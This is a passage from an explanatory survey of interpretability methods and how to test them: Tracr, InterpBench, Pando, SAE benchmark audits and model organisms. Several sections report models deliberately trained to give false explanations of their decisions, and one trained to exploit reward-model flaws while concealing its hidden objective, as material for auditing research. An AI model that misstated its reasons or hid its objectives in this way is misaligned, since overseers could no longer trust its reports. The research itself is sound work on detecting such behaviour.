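The most ambitious reply is that networks already have a preferred set of parts, their neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes of a layer changes what it computes. For example, applying the ReLU to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). The results differ, so the ReLU distinguishes the original axes from rotated ones. This argument does not cover the residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers read from and add to, because no such function acts on each of its coordinates. Many SAEs are trained on the residual stream.

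Preferred axes are useful only if people can understand them. Cammarata argues that if networks packed unrelated concepts together at random, they could do so in many almost equally good ways, and we would learn almost nothing from the grouping in any one neuron. Cammarata's evidence against such packing comes from InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. Almost no neurons in its last layer were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture that left its size and training data unchanged, 99–100% were easy to interpret. In versions that varied 300-fold in size, smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

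The evidence from language models is also substantial. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of a Qwen model, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could be used to tell passages where the neurons fired from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which suggests that neurons may also provide meaningful directions in the residual stream. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

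The share of neurons that count as interpretable depends on the standard. Cammarata says the 90% estimate for Qwen3-32B changes with how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single thing. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this estimate is not directly comparable with Cammarata's 2023 figure of 1.7% for an older model. The closest to a direct comparison is a Hindustan Times report that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that older model.

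These findings make neurons a serious alternative to learned dictionaries. Neurons also avoid the problem of seeds, because everyone who studies the same network starts with the same neurons. But the concepts are still not unique. Cammarata's own experiments show that the division into concepts becomes finer as a network grows, and a network retrained from another seed would have different neurons. The findings also don't settle how the neurons combine into a rule. Méloux and colleagues assigned every gate in their circuits to one of the network's own neurons and still found 45,543 valid labellings.

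## Test networks whose internal rule is known

Nothing in Méloux and colleagues' experiment marked any of their many logic-gate labellings as correct. If researchers choose the mechanism themselves, they can mark a tool's answer right or wrong. How much they can mark depends on what they plant:

| What researchers plant | What they then know | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Features, in made-up activations | Which directions exist and when each is on | How a network would compute with them |
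| A task rule, in the training labels | The correct answer to every input | The steps the network takes |
| A mechanism, in the weights | The steps and where each one happens | Whether ordinary training produces similar networks |
| A behaviour, through fine-tuning | What the model decides and which inputs matter | How the weights produce the behaviour, and what else the training changed |

Synthetic activations, such as those of SynthSAEBench, can therefore test only whether a tool finds features. Training labels are also a weak way to plant a rule, as the Clock and Pizza networks and OthelloGPT showed. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) notes that proofs about what transformers can compute do not show how trained ones compute it. Its method searches small trained transformers for a short program that does the same job, and often found one when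 the network also worked on inputs longer than those in training. The researchers knew the task in advance but had to discover the mechanism.

### Compiling a program into weights

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to write the mechanism by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose instructions match the parts of a transformer. One type changes the value at each position separately, as a layer of ReLU neurons does. The other selects which positions each position reads from and averages their values, as an attention head does.

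Their main example calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It has three lines:

1. Set is_x to 1 where the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

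Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's variables, showing which depend on which.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take.
3. It translates each instruction into a ready-made attention head or block of neurons.
4. It arranges these pieces in layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.
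6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The example's residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the inputs. A layer of neurons writes is_x into one of the other two, and an attention head writes the fraction into the last. The head gives each selected position a score of 1 and every other position a score of 0, then multiplies the scores by 100 before converting them into weights. A selected position outweighs an unselected one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so nearly all the attention is split equally among the selected positions. At the token "c", the head averages 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3.

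A reader can follow the program line by line in these 14 numbers, which is convenient for teaching but makes the test easy. Most of the weights are zero, no features are in superposition, and every variable keeps its own dimensions even in layers that do not use it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) traces some of this to RASP itself, where selections are all-or-nothing and variables take discrete values. Trained attention heads, by contrast, usually spread their attention unevenly.

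A tool might also succeed by learning patterns specific to the compiler. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a model to read compiled weights and write the original program. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it wrote behaved like the originals. They attribute this success to the simple form of compiled weights, so the result is little evidence that a model could read trained weights.

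Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained only a matrix that compresses and expands the stream, with a penalty for any layer whose output differed from the original. The "x" network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. It kept is_x and the fraction mostly separate, dropped the irrelevant tokens, and stored the position markers in overlapping directions, as expected from the work on superposition.

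A compressed network for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original stored each number's place in the sorted list by turning on one of several dimensions, while the compressed network seemed to store it as the size of a single value. The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training had adjusted only one matrix and penalised differences from the original's layer outputs. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled networks as a minimum bar for a tool.

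### Training a network to follow a program

Researchers can also train a network to have the right internal steps instead of writing its weights. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes one version, called interchange intervention training. Researchers first match each variable in a program to a part of the network. As in the tests by Méloux and colleagues, they then copy one part's activation from a run on a "source" input into a run on a "base" input. They make the same swap in the program and adjust the network's weights until its output matches the program's.

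Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes "A and B". Its two middle neurons should represent A and B separately, but each also picks up a little of the other input:

- first neuron = 0.45A + 0.05B
- second neuron = 0.05A + 0.50B

The network outputs "yes" if the sum of its two neurons exceeds 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are on and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four outputs are correct. But the network and the program can disagree after a swap. For example, if only A is on in the source and only B is on in the base, copying the program's first variable from the source to the base gives A = 1 and B = 1, so the program outputs "yes". Copying the corresponding neuron in the network gives a sum of 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, so the network outputs "no".

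There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two neurons to swap, which makes 32 possible swaps. The network matches the program on 26 of them, or 81.25%. One training update raised this to 100% without changing any of the four ordinary answers. Training can therefore target the intended mechanism as well as correct answers.

The method swaps only the parts of the network that match something in the program, so it can miss other parts that affect the output. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that computes 3x + 2. A network might have an intended part that outputs 3x + 2 and two spare parts that output x and −x. The spare parts cancel, so the network's answers are right and every swap of the intended part gives the right result, even though the network does extra work that isn't in the program. For x = 1, the network outputs 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Swapping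 in the first spare part's value from a run with x = 4 changes the output to 5 + 4 − 1 = 8.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for such changes and called the result strict interchange intervention training. Its loss has three terms:

loss = w₁ × L(y, N(b)) + w₂ × L(P(b, V from s), N(b, v from s)) + w₃ × L(y, N(b, u from s))

Here L measures how far apart two outputs are, b is the base input, s is the source input, and y is the correct answer for b. P is the program and N is the network.

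- The first term rewards correct answers in ordinary use.
- The second rewards the network for responding like the program when a variable V and its matching part v both take their values from s.
- The third penalises any change in the answer when a spare part u takes its value from s.

In the example, swapping the spare part changes the answer from 5 to 8, so with squared error the third term would add 9 times its weight. Gupta and colleagues set w₁ and w₂ to 1 and w₃ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

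### InterpBench

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained in this way. For 85 of them, the mechanism comes from a Tracr program. The other completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Its mechanism is a simplified version of a circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2. Gupta and colleagues evaluated this network and 16 of the Tracr-based ones in detail. They trained the 16 until each passed every swap in the validation data, for both matched and spare parts.

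Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the networks really used the planted mechanisms. With the original training method, some parts outside the mechanism still had large effects on the output. With the strict method, swapping those parts or replacing them with their average values had little effect, but setting them to zero changed the output. This is probably because the third loss term only stops those parts from varying. If a part always outputs 2, swapping it has no effect, but the rest of the network may still depend on that 2. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted mechanisms may not fully describe how the networks work, though they note that many researchers distrust setting parts to zero.

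Gupta and colleagues checked in two ways how realistic the strictly trained networks were. First, in the network that counts "x" tokens, the weights in one layer had nearly the same distribution as in an ordinarily trained network, whereas the weights from Tracr were mostly zero. The second check used ACDC, a method that finds a circuit by testing which connections it can cut without changing the output much. They removed the parts that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured the remaining accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen cases, the strictly trained networks resembled ordinary ones more closely than the compiled networks did. These checks make the networks more credible as test cases, but a network with ordinary-looking weights can still have a neater internal structure than ordinary training would produce.

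Because the true connections are known, Gupta and colleagues could rank five circuit-finding methods by how likely each is to score a true connection above a false one.

| Method | How it judges a connection or part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Cuts it and measures the change | Best overall |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the change from gradients at several points | Not distinguishable from ACDC |
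| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns which connections to keep | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing on parts | Learns which parts to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the change from one gradient | Poor |

Earlier comparisons used circuits that people had worked out by hand, and found no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. The new ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that the networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to 100% accuracy on all the swaps, and small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

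Later researchers have used the same networks to learn how methods fail. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested a new method, CircuitLasso, which scored the same as attribution patching with integrated gradients on 11 of 16 networks. For both methods, at least three quarters of the errors were missed connections. Missing a connection could turn the rule "yes if A and B" into "yes if A".

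*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested scores that measure how well a circuit preserves a network's behaviour, which researchers use when they don't know the network's true mechanism. Three such scores all ranked the worse circuit higher in 3,019 of 45,267 comparisons (about 7%) between automatically found circuits in these networks. The same happened in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons on another set of tasks, where nobody had planted the mechanisms. Agreement between indirect scores therefore doesn't prove that they are right.

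Planting a known rule in a network is difficult, however. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 more programs using the same training method. One program did not compile in time, and 21 produced networks that failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, leaving eight. The surviving networks are probably biased towards programs that transformers learn easily. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, needed 70 hours on a powerful graphics processor to train its own network for indirect objects, which had only six layers.

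### Several mechanisms in one network

Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because each network performs one task and has too few features for superposition. The benchmark whose mechanisms are best understood therefore provides little evidence about sparse autoencoders, the most widely used unsupervised tool.

In 2024 a researcher named Evan tried to close this gap by training several known circuits into one network. The circuits used different attention heads but shared the same layers of neurons, which Evan hoped would lead some neurons to serve several tasks. Two tasks involved brackets, such as checking that every opening bracket has a partner, and two involved removing repeated letters. A marker at the start of each input identified the task.

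Evan also changed the strict training method. Swapping one spare part at a time can miss cases where two spare heads both carry the answer and a later layer ignores whichever one doesn't match. Evan therefore swapped a random subset of the spare parts together, half of them on average. Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a network trained on them could score about 99% by always answering "unbalanced". To make the planted steps matter, Evan built a dataset that included balanced strings and strings that failed in different ways.

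The project ended before anyone checked whether the neurons were shared between tasks or trained an SAE on them. Evan also expected that if an SAE failed to find the planted variables, the failure would be hard to interpret, because either the SAE could be at fault or the training could have produced a different mechanism. The concern was reasonable, because when Evan reviewed the first networks released with InterpBench, some did not work as intended and others had memorised their answers.

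### Pando: decision rules added by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a working language model produces a more realistic test network, but researchers don't know its mechanism. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of Google's Gemma-2-2B, each to follow its own hidden decision rule. They wanted to know whether tools for inspecting a model's internals help someone predict its decisions better than talking to it alone would.

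In one of three scenarios, the model recommends whether to buy a car. Each car has ten fields. Five have two values each (brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition) and five are numbers (year, horsepower, fuel economy, seats and price). The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses between one and four of the fields. A tree of depth 2 might be "if the car is used, buy it if it costs less than $45,000; if it is new, buy it if it costs less than $60,000". A tree of depth d uses d fields but has 2ᵈ − 1 splits, so a tree of depth 4 has 15 splits to recover.

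Each model learned its rule from 100,000 examples phrased in about 1,000 different ways. Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it made more than 95% of its decisions correctly on new cars described in a format it had not seen. They also controlled what the model would say about its decisions:

- With faithful explanations, training taught the model to give its true reason, such as "yes, because condition = Used".
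- With no explanations, the model learned only to answer "yes" or "no".
- With false explanations, the model learned to cite a second tree that used none of the same fields.

Twenty models for each combination of scenario, depth and type of explanation make 720.

For each tested model, the language model GPT-5.1 received ten cars with the tested model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool for the same cars, and wrote down the rule it inferred. Another language model, GPT-4.1, applied that rule to 90 more cars, and the score was how often the results matched the tested model's decisions. The cars, instructions and language models were the same for every tool, so differences in the scores should come from the tools' output.

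The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The fifth row gives the result of a simple trick, in which the tester starts the model's reply with the model's own decision followed by "because" and lets the model continue.

| Information added to the ten decisions | No explanations | Faithful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Gradient attribution (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
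| Gradient attribution (plain) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| The model's own continuation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Plain gradient attribution measures how much a small change to each word would affect the difference between the "yes" and "no" outputs, then adds up the results for each field. RelP is a variant that changes how the calculation passes back through the layers. When the model's explanations were absent or false, these methods added about three to five percentage points. SAEs and circuit tracing, which links learned features into a graph, gave no reliable benefit. When the model's explanations were faithful, they worked better than any internal tool.

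Knowing the general form of the rule helped almost as much as having access to the model's activations and weights. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that sampled 200,000 decision trees, kept the ones that fitted the ten decisions, and combined their votes. The program did not use the model's activations or weights, but it scored 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones, close to the gradient methods.

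Even the best tool rarely recovered a complicated rule. Without explanations, RelP's accuracy fell from 96.6% at depth 1 to 60.8% at depth 4, where guessing would score about 50%. It was better at identifying the relevant fields, with an average F1 of 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the ten decisions alone. A tester could often name the fields that mattered but not the thresholds or how the conditions combined.

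### How much internal access can add

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on what any tool can contribute. Suppose D is the set of known decisions, V is the model's explanation, W is the tool's output, X is a new car and Y is the model's decision about it. Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the listed information, which always includes X. Then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

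Here, I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool reveals about the decision beyond what the other evidence reveals. The proof starts from the best predictor, which always chooses the more likely answer. If the probability of "yes" is p, this predictor is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. The tool can improve this only by changing p, and the average improvement cannot exceed the average change in p. Pinsker's inequality then bounds that average change in terms of I.

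For example, suppose that "yes" and "no" look equally likely without the tool, and that its output raises the probability of "yes" to 60% half the time and lowers it to 40% the other half. The true gain in accuracy is ten percentage points. The information is 0.0201 nats, which gives a limit of 10.03 points, so the bound is almost exact here. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, the information is zero and no tool can help. Researchers who ignore this when designing a test might credit a tool with finding something that a simple question would have revealed.

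The bound also implies that extra information never lowers an ideal predictor's accuracy. Circuit tracing lowered accuracy by 1.7 points without explanations and by 2.3 points with faithful ones, so the language model that read its long output was not an ideal predictor. Some of the poor results could therefore be due to the language model.

### What the tools picked up

To evaluate the tools separately from the people who read their output, Zhong and colleagues analyzed the importance scores that each tool gave to the five binary fields in 80 car-purchase models. They measured how much of the variation in these scores came from which field was scored, its value, and whether the hidden rule used it.

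| Tool | Which field | Its value | Part of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Most active SAE latents | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE latents, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The logit lens translates a model's intermediate activations into words. Each field's logit lens score depended mostly on which field it was, regardless of whether the model used it. SAE latents described cars, brands and prices, but contained almost no sign of the rule. Across all ten fields, the SAE scores distinguished relevant fields from irrelevant ones no better than chance. Even a reader with perfect judgement would therefore have learned little about the rule from these outputs, at least in the form the experiment used.

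The result applies to SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original Gemma model. Zhong and colleagues did not retrain them on the fine-tuned models, so the SAEs may have had no latents for what the fine-tuning added. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning to keep the models closer to the original did not help noticeably, but it is not a substitute for retraining the SAEs. The result may also depend on how the models were trained, since Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that tool results shift with the training method.

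The setup also suited gradient attribution. Each field appeared in the input as particular words, and the researchers supplied the list of fields and the two possible answers. The method only had to identify which of those fields mattered, as the decision trees did for OthelloGPT. It would not have discovered the concept of price if the researchers had not listed it. Zhong and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that gradients can identify relevant inputs and that these SAEs did not, but it doesn't show whether a better unsupervised method could find both the fields and the rule.

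### Designing a fair test

Pando's black-box baseline, which uses the same decisions but no information from inside the model, should be standard. The 74.9% accuracy with SAE latents would look like a moderate success on its own, but comparison with the baseline suggests that the latents added nothing.

A test also needs a control network in which the planted rule is absent. Heap and colleagues showed why this matters when they found that SAEs trained on random transformers earned good description scores. In Pando, models with other rules serve a similar purpose. One way of selecting SAE latents produced descriptions that mentioned a car's condition about 123 times, on average, when condition was part of the rule and about 110 times when it was irrelevant. Frequent mentions of condition are therefore little evidence that the SAE found the rule. A network with random weights would be a useful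 addition because it shows how much of a score comes from the inputs alone.

Every model should have a fresh rule, as in Pando. If all the networks share one rule, developers can adjust a tool until it finds that rule, and a language model acting as the tester may have read the answer. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) warns that such leaks can invalidate a benchmark. Using many models also reduces the influence of luck. When Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try to improve their tools, the same code scored 83.5% in one run on four models and 77.3% in the next. Over about 25 hours and 78 attempts, the agent improved on RelP by only one or two points.

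Finally, the people who run the test should not know what they are looking for. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group taught a model about 52 invented flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal why it did so. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the training data, did not.

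The fastest team used an SAE, and one of its researchers found the revealing training documents in 90 minutes. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same prompt worked equally well. The search was less useful when it started from one of the model's odd recipes, because it returned only other recipes. For the same recipe, the SAE still showed latents about flaws in the scoring system, and turning those latents on and off changed whether the model added chocolate.

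## What a good test score shows about a network whose rules are unknown

Researchers test tools on planted structure so that they can use them on networks whose rules nobody knows. Someone who trusts a tool on an unfamiliar network because it did well in such tests relies on this argument:

1. The tool recovers planted structure.
2. The test score measures recovery.
3. The unfamiliar network resembles the test in the respects that matter to the tool.
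4. So the tool's output on the unfamiliar network is probably right.

The conclusion needs all three premises. A tool can get a high score because the score measures something other than recovery. It can also recover planted directions perfectly but fail on a network whose features are not single directions.

### What the tool has recovered

A good score on a planted test usually supports trusting a tool only for the same kind of output, from the same version of the tool, under similar conditions. In Pando, for example, gradient attribution often identified the fields that a model's hidden rule used, but rarely the thresholds. TopK autoencoders recovered nearly all planted features only when every feature was equally common.

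Researchers can also help a tool score well without meaning to. Several experiments gave k-means the true number of clusters, or gave a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the true average number of active features. In others, researchers tried many settings and reported the ones that recovered the most. Neither is possible when the network's structure is unknown. A fairer test fixes the method for choosing settings in advance, without using the planted answer, and then measures recovery.

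Even a reliable success rate isn't enough to show how likely a single finding is to be correct, because that also depends on how common the rule is, and a rule that is common in the test networks may be rare elsewhere. Suppose a tool reports a certain rule in 80% of the networks that have it and in 10% of those that don't. If half the test networks have the rule, 89% of the tool's reports are correct. If only one unfamiliar network in 50 has it, then among 1,000 networks the tool, with the same error rates, makes 16 correct reports and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct.

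### Whether the score measures recovery

On language models, researchers have to use indirect scores, and a bad score can make a bad tool look good. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, by David Chanin, audits six scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin examined them in three ways:

- Rerunning a score on the same SAE with different random seeds, which should change nothing.
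- Following the scores during training, when a measure of quality should generally rise.
- Comparing the scores with true recovery on the planted features of SynthSAEBench.

Two scores failed more than one of these tests. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with classifiers that recognise, for example, different professions from a model's activations. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures whether that classifier's accuracy falls more than the others'. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, trained on data in which, say, all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

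If s is the standard deviation of the score over five reruns, the single scores of two SAEs have to differ by about 3.93 × s to be reliably different.

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, "sae-probes" version | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Descriptions written by a language model | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 latent, original version | 0.722 | 0.035 |
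| SCR, removing 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, removing 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the average score. In the comparison between trained and partly random SAEs, the scores from probing with one latent differed by only 0.03 between the trained SAE and the one with a random decoder. If those scores were as noisy as Chanin's, a single gap of that size would be too small to interpret.

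TPP and SCR scores both fell during training when the test removed 500 latents. If the scores measured an SAE's quality, this would mean that training makes it worse. At SCR's usual setting of 10 latents, the score fell for two of the four SAEs. Chanin also trained four similar versions of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other 27, a different version scored best with each of the three training seeds.

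The comparison with planted features included an artificial "perfect" SAE with the true directions and strengths. SCR at its usual setting ranked this SAE below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents, the rank correlation between SCR and true recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP at its usual setting had a correlation of about zero with true recovery. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

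Probing did much better, with a correlation with true recovery of between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts built from features that the SAEs had room to learn. The most reliable score in the audit was sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original version's five. Probing scores can still saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single planted features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' average match with the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

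The audit is strong evidence against TPP and SCR, since a score that ranks the right answer below wrong ones has failed. It is weaker evidence in favour of probing, because a good correlation on synthetic features may not carry over to a language model. Even when Chanin varied the synthetic data within reasonable limits, SCR's correlation with true recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a researcher who had tried only the most favourable version would have approved it. Chanin could not check two other scores against planted features, because they need concepts with ordinary-language names.

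### Tuning a tool to one benchmark

A score can measure recovery well and still become misleading once people optimise for it, partly because of luck. Suppose 78 versions of a tool are equally good and their scores differ only through noise, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The top scorer will typically be nearly five points above the average, and most of that advantage will vanish in a new test.

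A tool can also score well because it has adapted to real but peculiar features of the test data. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin suspects that this explains part of Claude's success in improving SAEs on SynthSAEBench. Claude's encoder made a first estimate of the active latents, calculated what that estimate left unexplained, and adjusted the estimate by 0.3 times the resulting correction. This worked well on the benchmark but seemed to break on language models. With a smaller correction, Chanin could not distinguish any benefit from noise. Checking one change properly on language models can cost more than $1,000 in computing, partly because SAEBench scores are noisy.

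Bussmann had a group of Claude agents work on the same task, and they scored even higher with a different method. Their method switches off any active latent that can be removed without making the reconstruction worse, which turned out to be about a third of them. The method suits data in which each activation is a sum of separate planted directions, but Bussmann had not tested it on a language model.

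Testing on fresh cases reveals some of this overfitting. When an AI agent tried to improve the tools in Pando, Zhong and colleagues let it develop them only on car-purchase models that gave no explanations. On those models, its final version was 2.0 percentage points more accurate than the best existing method. The advantage fell to 1.4 points in scenarios the agent had not used, and to 0.8 points on models that gave false explanations. This decline is consistent with overfitting, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it may be partly due to chance.

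*MIB*, a benchmark that applies interpretability methods to ordinary language models, keeps one set of test questions private. For the task of completing sentences such as "John gave a drink to", the private set has names and objects that don't appear in the public data. This prevents a tool from scoring well by memorising examples, though it could still be tuned to the type of sentence. Chanin's plan to build many synthetic models with different properties should protect better, because a tool would have to work despite changes in the structure itself.

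### Whether the test resembles the unfamiliar network

Researchers know more about a network's mechanism when they force it to follow a particular algorithm, as with the InterpBench networks, but both the algorithm and the training may be unlike those of ordinary networks.

Synthetic activations have a similar problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is realistic because it reproduces patterns seen on language models. In both settings, for example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction, while matching pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests. This is evidence of resemblance, but much of it comes from comparison with SAEBench, and some SAEBench scores later failed Chanin's audit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that they could not know how many features to plant or how strongly to correlate them, and that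 language models may have properties nobody has thought to imitate. Such choices can affect which SAE design does best. Matryoshka SAEs usually matched the planted directions best, but the older L1 design did so when each feature's strength varied much more from one occurrence to the next.

Researchers have studied resemblance most closely in model organisms, language models they fine-tune to have a known behaviour. Minder and colleagues (2025) examined 33 of them in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts, averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens, and translated these averages into words. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the top words included "culinary". For a model that had learned a preference for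 cats from training only on lists of numbers, they included "cat" and "kitty".

An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good as one that could only talk to the models at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting, in which the model adds a constant signal for what its fine-tuning examples have in common. When they removed the signal, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on other text. A behaviour learned during broad training might leave no such signal, so a tool that depends on the signal could do very well on model organisms and fail elsewhere.

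Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the signal in their experiments, which suggested an easy way to make the tests more realistic, but later work shows that this does not reliably make a behaviour harder to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training recipes. Six used example conversations to imitate, documents that reflected the quirk, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO), each with and without unrelated data. For the seventh, they altered the data in the model's own original DPO training, so that the quirk arose during an ordinary stage of its development.

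Within each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all the models showed the behaviour about equally often, but it was still much easier to find in some models than in others. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data substantially lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

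Szablewski and colleagues also had clean models learn the quirks from the outputs of the trained models. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in these "students". For students of DPO-trained models, the figure was 5.6%. One possible reason is that a student never sees the stylistically odd data that first taught the quirk. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk they tested this way, so the differences between training methods are probably not just due to chance. SAEs produced so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

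The best results generally came from comparing a model with its original version. The tests may differ from the intended use in this way too, because many advanced models have no natural counterpart without the behaviour in question.

Training can also damage a model in ways that affect the tools. In their study of model organisms, Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of Pando's car-purchase models with DPO, keeping the same original model and hidden rules. The released versions had scored 85.7% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality. Their written reasoning was easy to tell from the original's, and one released model wrote nothing when asked to explain a decision. Retraining significantly improved general knowledge, chat quality and the naturalness of the reasoning.

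Wang and colleagues then checked whether these improvements went together with better recovery of the hidden rules. They found a significant link for the logit lens, which tended to become more useful in the models whose knowledge and chat quality improved most. Changes in the measures of model quality explained an additional 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens's accuracy changed. Across 19 models from the Lottery study, logit lens results also had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge.

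Healthier models are not always easier to read. Wang and colleagues also trained models to have medical biases, then used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to look for words related to the bias. For a bias about race, they found more such words in models with higher medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49), but for a bias about gender, they found fewer in models with better chat quality (−0.40). These are correlations, so something else about the training might explain both the models' abilities and the tools' results.

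One way to reduce the damage is to move the model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

With q = 1 the fine-tuned model is unchanged, and with q = 0 the planted behaviour is gone. For one model with a bias about age, q = 0.8 left the rate of biased answers almost unchanged, while values of 0.6 or less weakened the bias too much. As q fell, medical accuracy and the naturalness of the reasoning moved back towards the original model's. These changes make the test better in the respects Wang and colleagues measured, but they don't show that the planted behaviour works the way a naturally acquired one would.

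### Whether failures carry over better than successes

Because planted tests are simplified, some researchers claim only that a tool's failures carry over to real networks, even if its successes do not. Zhong and colleagues write that success on Pando "does not guarantee success on harder tasks and setups". They regard failures as more informative, because methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are "unlikely to solve the harder real-world auditing problem". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "controlled lower-bound test". Every feature in it is a direction, as SAEs assume, so designs that fail on it "have little hope on real LLMs".

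This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the test to be realistic. But the test must be at least as easy as the real task for the tool in question, and a test can be easier in some respects and harder in others. Pando's task is easier because the fields have names and the rules are short. But fine-tuning had damaged the released models, and repairing the damage was associated with better results for the logit lens. Its poor results in the original experiment might therefore be partly due to how the models were made. The SAEs in Pando were also at a disadvantage, because other researchers had trained them on the model before it was fine-tuned.

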